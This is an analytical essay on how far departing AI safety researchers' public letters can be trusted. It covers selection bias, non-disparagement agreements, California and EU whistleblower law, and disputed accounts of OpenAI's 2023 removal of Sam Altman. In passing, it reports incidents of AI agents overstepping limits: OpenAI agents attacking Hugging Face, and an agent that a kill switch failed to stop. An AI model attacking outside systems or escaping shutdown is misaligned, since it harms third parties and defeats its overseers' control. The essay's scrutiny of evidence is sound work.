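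His essay in *The Atlantic* makes a much broader claim, that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to achieve "the level of care that I believe is needed". Here he is describing a pattern and judging the company by his own standard. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing systems and fixing the problems that emerge "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". An outsider can assess that argument without trusting him. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that his examples include the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and a "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent. The passages these outlets quote do not identify a launch that went ahead too early or a warning that a manager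 rejected.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, offers some support for this, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents. But those pauses followed the incidents, which is how Robinson says the company works, so his criticism and OpenAI's reply can both be true. Data on how often staff asked for a delay and how often they got one would be more informative.

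Leike's posts were more specific, at least about his own team. Lawfare quotes him as writing that it had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", meaning the computing power it needed for research. Leike was responsible for the team, so he would have known what it had asked for and received. His best-known line, quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, extended the complaint to the whole company: "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare inferred that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously and added that Leike had "said as much", but he did not write that in the quoted posts. A company can take a risk seriously and still give the people working on it too few resources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in public that Leike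 was right that the company had a lot more to do. Altman thereby conceded the general point but did not confirm that the company had refused any particular request.

Sharma's letter is mostly thanks. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, written under the name mrinank, he praises his colleagues' kindness and integrity and lists work he is proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic put into use. Former colleagues could confirm or deny his account of this work. Only one sentence criticises the company. He writes that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society, and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He does not say what the pressures were, where they came from, or whether anyone gave in to them.

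The press made the sentence sound more specific. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that the safety team faces the pressures, and omits Sharma's remark about himself. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* lists the industry's "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, among the crises he feared. In the letter, he mentions sycophancy as a subject he was glad to have studied.

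Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. The advertising was public knowledge, and much of her essay in *The New York Times* concerned what would follow from it. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig expected these promises to weaken because the company was "building an economic engine" that would work against them. Her forecast was based on incentives and supported by a comparison with Facebook, whose history outsiders also know.

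She was closer to inside knowledge when she wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". A researcher can observe which studies her employer starts and cancels, but the excerpts in Global News don't mention any. The evidence that the company changed its position on advertising is better. In 2024 Altman called advertisements a "last resort", and by February 2026 he was defending them as a way to pay for free access. Outsiders can see that change too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will break its promises about how the advertisements work.

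*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of a company's strategy. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before he published the letter. He writes that the company at first doubted whether it should do research to make AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see accelerating progress as desirable. Anthropic started in 2021, so he cannot have witnessed the earliest part of this history, and may have learned it from colleagues or public statements.

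Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that he says Anthropic abandoned under competitive pressure. The company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a company does not store its customers' prompts. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) confirms the first change, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes it as the removal of a core safety commitment. Neither source establishes why Anthropic made it. Zarkesh led an infrastructure team and does not say that he attended the discussions, so he may have inferred the reason from the timing.

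His most interesting claim about procedure is that he was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He was inside the company for almost two years and could well have noticed this. But he gives no example of a proposal that failed to clear the bar, and some decisions did. He credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run, moving many researchers to safety work and admitting external evaluators. Some of these steps seem to date from after he left, in which case he was judging them as an outsider.

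### What colleagues believe

Benton's post contains even less about decisions. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, calls for more disclosure and predicts much worse incidents. He does not describe any meeting, launch or refusal. He writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack "partly" by luck, but he does not describe a near miss.

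Benton writes that many of the people he worked with at Anthropic are "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". His former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Benton says that Hubinger means it and was working on the problem long before there was money in it.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". His account is useful evidence on whether AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, as some sceptics suspect, because employees, unlike outsiders, can hear what colleagues say when no customer or investor is present. Two people who still worked at Anthropic, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then supported him in public. Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote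 in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

The four accounts are not fully independent, because Benton, Hubinger and Marks were all responding to Coxon, and Hubinger had been Benton's manager. But Hubinger was reporting his own belief, and his colleagues could hardly have misled him about that. Together the accounts make it very likely that some senior researchers at Anthropic are sincerely afraid, but they do not establish how many. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but Nolan's article gives no figures for this.

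A sincere forecast can also be wrong. Insiders may see models months before the public, which helps them predict the next release, but nobody has witnessed the loss of control they fear. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The questions did not have Hubinger's ten-year limit, so he is more worried than the similar figures suggest. Still, many researchers without access to Anthropic's latest models had given substantial probabilities years earlier.

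Coxon's broadest charge was that neither company "is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

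That admission is quite credible, because it weakened his case and he could easily have left it out. It makes his criticism of Anthropic mostly a forecast. But it is only weak evidence that Anthropic had never compromised, since a researcher who spent four months on pretraining could have missed a compromise.

### Whether the statements serve their authors

In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore raises the suspicion that some resignations are "self-exonerating advertisements". On this reading, a researcher who helped build a dangerous technology resigns publicly to look responsible, and perhaps to attract the next employer.

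Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems and could benefit from his post, which urges companies to submit to independent assessments. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI, and Anthropic benefited from doubts about its rival. But people tend to choose jobs that suit their opinions, so someone who sincerely believed in outside assessment would be likely to join METR and recommend its kind of work. Benton's new job also casts little doubt on his claim about frightened colleagues, since Hubinger confirmed the part about himself.

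The other five fit the idea of a job advertisement less well. Sharma wrote that he might study poetry and would be silent for a while. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to the charge that he was advertising Anthropic's technology, but he still held OpenAI shares, which might also rise in value if people thought AI was extremely powerful.

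People who speak out can also lose access to information. Former employees no longer see new test results or internal messages, and companies may be reluctant to hire or consult someone who has publicly criticised an employer. This loss also affects the evidence, because an account that was accurate on the author's last day becomes out of date. Robinson accepted this loss with some regret. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of direction, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

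The suspicion that staff who leave are excusing their past work is harder to dismiss. Robinson led the writing of the reports that accompanied OpenAI's launches, and Coxon and Zarkesh helped Anthropic build more capable models. Wanting to justify themselves could have made them judge the companies more harshly, but it is unlikely to have led Zarkesh to invent a change to a published commitment.

Zarkesh writes about this more openly than the others. He says he did not appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. Anthropic justified its work partly by arguing that less responsible companies would otherwise lead. Zarkesh argues that this gave employees an incentive to keep thinking badly of those competitors, because thinking better of them would have made their own work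 harder to justify.

Zarkesh's argument gives outsiders a reason to discount what current employees say about rival companies. Coxon had told Axios in September that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The two men worked in different parts of Anthropic, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but Zarkesh wrote later and had probably read Coxon's remarks.

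But people who leave a company can still engage in motivated reasoning. Zarkesh says he had hundreds of conversations in the three months after he left, with staff at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Some of them had their own reasons to dislike Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a report from a Chinese technology site, relays his view that he had been too prejudiced against Altman. He may have corrected an old bias or started to form a new one. He also says that his reservations became much stronger after he left, so his letter is better evidence of what he believed in November than of why he resigned in August.

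### Satisfied leavers and staff who stay

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, published a much warmer account. Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, reports that French-Owen left without drama and was "craving a fresh start". In his blog post, French-Owen wrote that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders might guess, mainly on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons, and less on theoretical ones such as an AI that seeks power.

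This partly answers Leike, but the two men differ less than it seems. French-Owen arrived the month Leike left, and Leike's team worked on the sort of long-term risk that French-Owen thought received less attention. French-Owen described, with some pride, how a small group built and launched OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, in seven weeks. Robinson complained about the company's speed and French-Owen enjoyed it, so their agreement that OpenAI moved very fast is more convincing than either account alone. Neither account shows that speed made Codex unsafe. The company grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees during French-Owen's year there, so few people could have known more than a small part of it.

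Companies can review favourable accounts before publication. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about his move from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic, disclosed that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. He said that he was speaking only for himself. Such a review may not lead to any changes, but an author who expects one may write more carefully. Few authors disclose these reviews.

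Many people leave without saying why. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists senior safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024, including John Schulman, who went to Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who later joined a start-up founded by another former OpenAI executive. The departures are documented, but the motives are much less clear. A researcher may go to a rival because of safety, money, friends or a more interesting project.

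When safety staff leave without saying why, former colleagues often supply the reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and unprepared for it. Kokotajlo was in a good position to count his colleagues, but his explanation is a claim about the motives of more than a dozen people, each of whom could have confirmed or corrected it.

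### Contracts and dismissals

A former employee's silence is particularly hard to interpret if they have signed a promise to keep quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal certain information, whether or not it embarrasses the company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, sometimes even with facts that are already public.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements with no end date. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never taken any back. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. Two months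 later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

The silence of former OpenAI staff was almost worthless as evidence, because a contented employee and a critic who had signed one of these agreements would both have said nothing, or something polite. Until the agreements became public, outsiders could not know this and could easily have taken the silence as a sign of contentment.

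Confidentiality kept Sharma from publishing documents that might have supported the general impression he gave in his letter. In a footnote, he says that he explained the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about internal transparency and accountability. He would like to share them, but "internal confidentiality agreements" prevent it.

This may be why departure statements contain so many forecasts and judgements about culture and so few dates, meetings and test results. An outsider could check such details, but they are also the easiest for a company to claim as confidential. A vague letter is therefore little evidence that its writer had nothing specific to report. It isn't evidence of the opposite either, so readers should not fill in the missing details themselves.

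In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Bot Mutiny. Robinson resigned soon afterwards, but Bot Mutiny, summarising a TechCrunch article, notes that the article reported no connection. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* mentions the dismissals as part of a wider upheaval in OpenAI's safety division, alongside the earlier departure of its head, Johannes Heidecke. There is no direct evidence that these events had a single cause.

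An earlier case shows why the reasons for a dismissal are hard to establish. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had shared only a harmless planning document, and that the company had told him his memo to the board about poor security was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI denied that raising concerns led to his departure. The memo and the dismissal are undisputed, but the two sides disagree about the motive, and each has an obvious interest in its own version.

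A company has legitimate reasons to punish leaks, since the details of an advanced model could help criminals or foreign governments. But when a colleague is fired, other employees may not be able to tell whether he exposed a dangerous secret or embarrassed a manager, so they may decide not to disclose anything that could do either.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so.

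The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

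The Act also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Before the Act, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described in 2025, a company that ignored its own policy might have broken no law. Now, if a framework requires test results before a launch, an employee who saw a launch go ahead without them would have a violation to report.

The Act would have given little protection to most of the seven authors, even if all of them had left after it took effect. Coxon and Zarkesh probably fall outside its definition of covered staff, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. More importantly, the Act does not protect essays or posts on X. It also does not cover a general belief that a company is too optimistic, unless the employee can connect it to a specific danger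 or a breach.

The European Union gives somewhat more protection to people who speak publicly. Its Whistleblower Directive applies to current and former employees and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Someone who reports through the proper channels and sees no adequate action within the time limit, usually three months, may go public. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that a report to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. Contracts cannot remove these rights. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts confidential reports.

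The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods. Unlike a non-disparagement agreement, it deters lies more than true reports. But a safety researcher with dates and documents is safest taking them to an authority, so both laws probably keep the most specific accounts out of public view, and the public may continue to hear mainly general ones.

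### Who speaks and who does not

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because those who speak differ from those who do not. At a hypothetical company with 100 employees, 20 are critical of how it handles safety. Half of the critics speak publicly, but only 2% of the other 80 do, because satisfied employees rarely see a reason to write about their satisfaction. That makes 10 critics and an average of 1.6 others. Critics are then about 86% of those who speak, and an outsider might conclude that nearly everyone at the company is alarmed.

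Now suppose that the same company, with the same staff holding the same opinions, makes its leavers sign non-disparagement agreements and encourages contented staff to post about their work. Only 5% of the critics (one person) speak, while 10% of the others (eight people) do. Critics are now one in nine of the people who speak, or 11%.

The odds that someone who speaks is critical equal the odds that any employee is critical, multiplied by how often critics speak relative to other employees. The odds among the staff are 1 to 4. In the first case critics speak 25 times as often, so the odds among those who speak are 25 to 4. In the second they speak half as often, so the odds are 1 to 8. An outsider who knew the multiplier could calculate the odds among the staff from the odds among those who speak, but nobody knows it for a real company. It may also change quickly. Coxon's resignation prompted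 at least Benton, Hubinger and Marks to write within days, although their opinions had probably not changed that week.

Audiences also affect which accounts get attention. Fortune (2026) reports more than 100 million views for Coxon's resignation post, 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon was the least senior of the three, had spent only four months at the company and gave the starkest warning. A reader who learns about AI companies from what spreads on social media will hear mostly from the people who make the most alarming forecasts, who may not be the people who saw the most.

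The selection effect weakens claims about patterns far more than claims about single events. If one employee has the email that approved a launch, it doesn't matter that 99 others never wrote about it, but their silence matters a great deal if she says that "everyone" was worried. Even true accounts of single events can mislead as a group, since people are more likely to describe the one launch that went badly than the ten that went well.

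Public statements by current staff help to establish the minimum number of insiders who share a concern. Nolan mentions a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Many more people signed it than have published departure statements, and most presumably still had jobs to lose, so support for this demand extended beyond a handful of leavers. The signatories did not necessarily think their own employers were reckless, since someone can trust her company and still want a way to slow the whole industry.

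An anonymous survey of all staff would be much more informative. If 80 of the 100 employees answered honestly and 16 were critical, there would be between 16 and 36 critics in total, depending on the views of the other 20. In the first version of the example, the public statements show only that there are at least 10 critics and at most about 98.

Few surveys of this kind have been published. The one by AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in general, not the staff of particular companies. Landymore quotes from an internal staff survey, but a few selected quotations cannot show how common an opinion is. A company that surveys its own employees also chooses the questions and decides what to publish, and staff may doubt that their answers are anonymous. An outside body could reduce these problems by collecting the answers itself and publishing all the totals. It could also ask about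 events as well as opinions, for example whether an employee had personally seen a launch approved before the safety results were available.

California will soon provide a small substitute. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports that protected employees have made under the Act. It will include reports from people who were worried enough to contact the authorities but may never have spoken publicly, though it still won't cover those who told nobody.

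## Conflicting accounts of the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and four days later it agreed to take him back. Several of those involved have had to answer a lawyer's questions about the dispute, which people who publish a letter on leaving an AI company rarely have to do. At least three of the four directors who removed Altman have since given their reasons in public or under oath, and a lawsuit has made public some of what they and their colleagues wrote at the time.

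OpenAI's highest governance body was the board of a non-profit that controlled the business. Three of its six members worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the independent directors decided to remove Altman.

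- **Autumn 2023:** Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, complain about Altman to the independent directors. Sutskever sends them a 52-page memo.
- **17 November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman, makes Murati interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chairman. Brockman quits in protest.
- **21 November 2023:** With most employees demanding it, the board agrees to reinstate both men. D'Angelo keeps his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join him.
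- **8 December 2023:** Taylor and Summers hire the law firm WilmerHale to review the events.
- **8 March 2024:** OpenAI publishes a summary of the review and announces that Altman will rejoin the board.
- **May 2024:** Toner and McCauley publish their accounts.
- **1 October 2025:** Lawyers question Sutskever under oath for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who accuses its leaders of betraying its charitable mission.
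- **April and May 2026:** A jury in Oakland, California, hears the case.

### The first public accounts

OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that Altman's dismissal followed "a deliberative review process", after which the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with it. The board gave no example, so employees could not check the claim. The statement is still useful as a record of the board's stated reason, because the directors wrote it before they knew how badly the week would go.

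When Altman returned, he and Taylor, the new chairman, released messages to staff. In them, Altman neither admitted nor denied misleading anyone. He thanked Toner and McCauley and wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever. Taylor promised an independent review.

Toner gave a much fuller account on a podcast in May 2024. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied. She gave four examples:

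- The board had no advance notice of the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter.
- Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
- After she published an article that he disliked, he had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

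She added that two executives had told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, spoken of "psychological abuse", and sent supporting screenshots. She said the executives had since tried to play this down. In *The Economist* that week, she and McCauley wrote that senior leaders believed Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

Toner's examples are claims about specific events, so other people can confirm or deny them. This makes her account far more useful than the board's statement. But she conceded that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case. Her conclusion therefore depends on how many cases there were, and a listener who has heard four of them can't judge that.

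Taylor's written reply, which the podcast's host read out, addressed none of the four. He cited WilmerHale's conclusion that the dismissal had not been about product safety, and noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. That figure is good evidence of what employees wanted, but few of them could have known what Altman had told the directors.

Toner attributed employees' support for Altman partly to loyalty and an upcoming sale of shares, and partly to fear that he would retaliate. She cannot have asked most of these hundreds of people about their motives. The trial did establish the narrower point that a person could want Altman back and still distrust him. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had wanted Altman to return, according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She also said that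 Sutskever had signed a petition to reinstate him. She and Sutskever had both complained about Altman to the directors only weeks earlier.

### The law firm's review

According to OpenAI, WilmerHale spent three months interviewing dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. The firm examined the management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, as well as others it found itself.

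According to the published summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the board's statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also found that the directors acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that they acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

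The summary does not settle whether Altman lied. Trust can break down because a chief executive is dishonest or because directors are too suspicious, and conduct that does not require dismissal may still justify it. The firm found that the board had accurately stated its reasons, which confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid but does not establish whether they were right.

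OpenAI can reasonably defend the review. Neither Taylor nor Summers had belonged to the board that dismissed Altman, and the lawyers probably saw more of the evidence than any single insider had. The findings also did not entirely favor Altman. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith". D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, was still a director when the board unanimously declared its confidence in Altman. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he had been too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

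Critics object mainly to the secrecy. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not made the report available to "employees, the press or the public". Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified at the trial that nothing about the affair concerned her more than the firm's failure, as she saw it, to share what had really happened. Incentives are also a problem, because OpenAI had already reinstated Altman by the time Taylor and Summers hired the firm, and a finding that he had lied to directors would have embarrassed everyone who had agreed to his return. Their committee also released the summary, so the public has the client's version of the lawyers' findings.

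It is doubtful that a longer version of the summary exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers submitted "their report" on the day of the announcement, but journalists have since reported that there was no written report. OpenAI's announcement mentions a summary and several briefings to the committee, which is consistent with the lawyers delivering their review orally. If so, a future director or regulator could not compare the summary with the full findings. Vaughan could correct the Challenger commission's account only because so many documents and interview transcripts had survived.

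The review is most credible on how the board handled Altman's dismissal. Sutskever, who helped bring it about, agreed under oath that the process had been "rushed", and Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

### Sutskever's memos

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is probably the most informative document about Altman's removal. It records Sutskever answering questions under oath before the trial from both Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy.

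Sutskever had written two memos for the independent directors, one about Altman and one about Brockman. The directors had asked for the Altman memo, and Sutskever thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another. He confirmed to Molo that this had been his view and that he had thought dismissal was appropriate. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the directors' discussions.

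The memo was written at the time, so neither the November outcry nor the lawsuit can have influenced it. Its weakness is its sources, which Eddy identified by going through the memo one allegation at a time.

| Allegation | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misrepresented to Murati what Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought about a safety review | Murati, including screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
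| Altman's previous employer, Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was repeating a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap | Did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Murati, including screenshots | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of their meetings |
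| Altman told Sutskever and a researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | At least partly his own experience | Already knew what Altman had told him |

Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati and that it had not occurred to him to approach the other people he named. He had thought he knew Altman's position on the safety review, but his knowledge was second-hand, and he told Eddy, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had done so and had never discussed it with them.

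When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of Altman, he said no. In court the following May, he stood by his part in the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. That seems to conflict with the regret he expressed publicly in November 2023 (Fortune, 2023), but he may have regretted the consequences without changing his mind about Altman. He testified that executives had warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that he had definitely not wanted it destroyed.

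The screenshots are also stronger evidence than the hearsay, because a picture of a text message from Altman shows directly what he wrote, whoever passed it on. But most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had her own grievances and had largely chosen which messages the directors saw.

DW reports that Molo confronted Altman in court about seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy. That number is misleading because some of them had formed their opinions by talking to one another. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the directors relied on both. Together, their accounts should count as weaker evidence than those of seven independent witnesses, but stronger than that of one, because Sutskever had his own experience with Pachocki and the directors had dealt with Altman themselves.

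The phrase "a toxic culture of lying" shows how a report can gain authority as people repeat it. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders believed Altman had cultivated such a culture. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified the board "was hearing about" a toxic culture. When Molo later questioned Altman, according to DW, the claim was presented as a former director's testimony that Altman had fostered it.

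ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court his remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He also thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had reason to go easy on OpenAI, which makes his refusal to withdraw the charge of lying quite persuasive. His admissions about second-hand sources suited OpenAI's defence, but they also made him look careless, so he is unlikely to have invented them.

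### What Altman said about safety reviews

One dispute over Altman's honesty closely resembles the imaginary launch that went ahead before its test results. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. In recorded testimony that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need that board's review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer then asked her whether, "as you understand it", Altman's statement was true, and she testified that it was not.

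Murati heard Altman's statement herself, but only the legal department's lawyers, above all Kwon, could know at first hand what the department had decided. Sutskever described what appears to be the same episode in his memo and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not know whether it had gone through the safety board. Company records should show whether it had. They would be less help in establishing whether Altman lied or had misunderstood Kwon. Murati's sworn testimony does not settle that either, because she was asked only for her understanding.

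Musk's side made the larger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. According to The Mendocino Voice, he charged $1,500 an hour and was there to give opinions, not to establish facts. His answer is evidence about how non-profit boards ought to behave, but it doesn't make it more likely that Altman released the model without a review.

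All of this concerns what Altman told an executive. There is less evidence for Toner's separate claim that he misinformed the *directors* about safety processes. She heard what he told the board, but she would have needed information from employees or documents to know that it was inaccurate, and she gave no dates on the podcast. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* mentions the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the board's warning signs, and outsiders could at least investigate that event.

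Altman therefore probably told Murati something untrue about a safety review. She said so under oath, and Sutskever put screenshots about it in a memo long before there was a lawsuit. It is still disputed whether Altman knew it was untrue and how often he misled the board about such things.

### The launch of ChatGPT and the plan to remove Toner

The evidence about ChatGPT's launch is stronger. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, much as she had said two years earlier. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the launch happened without any communication with the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her. But Toner has no such connection, and Taylor did not contradict her when he had the opportunity.

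"The board" here must mean the directors who didn't work for OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have known. With that correction, what happened is nearly settled, but why Altman didn't inform the other directors remains unclear. Toner said the episode led her to believe that he "was not motivated" to help the board with its oversight. He may also have thought the product was too minor to tell directors about. Zilis said the entire board expressed "extreme concern" afterwards, and minutes or emails from that winter could confirm whether it did.

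Toner's fourth example, that Altman lied to other directors to have her removed, is harder to assess. Those conversations took place without her, so she must have learned about them from the directors involved. Transformer notes that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the same thing, but they may have had the same sources.

Sutskever, one of the directors Altman spoke to, testified that he and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave and that he had supported the idea at least once. He remembered her article as praising Anthropic, a rival company, and considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. This confirms that there was talk of removing her, but Sutskever did not say Altman had lied to him about it. He also had his own objection to the article, whereas Toner said its substance had nothing to do with Altman's dismissal. A message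 in which Altman misquoted one director to another would be much better evidence than either recollection.

### Why the directors acted

Toner had not claimed that a dangerous product led to the dismissal, so WilmerHale's finding about product safety did not answer her, though Taylor used it as if it did. She testified that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any one act. McCauley similarly said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman. Directors who think they are getting false information about safety procedures have a safety problem as well as a loss of trust, so the finding is compatible with both women's accounts. The two women and the company mainly disagree about whether Altman had earned the distrust.

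Sutskever's testimony gives another reason for the timing. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had therefore made up his mind well before the independent directors asked him for evidence, and someone who has already reached a conclusion tends to collect evidence that supports it.

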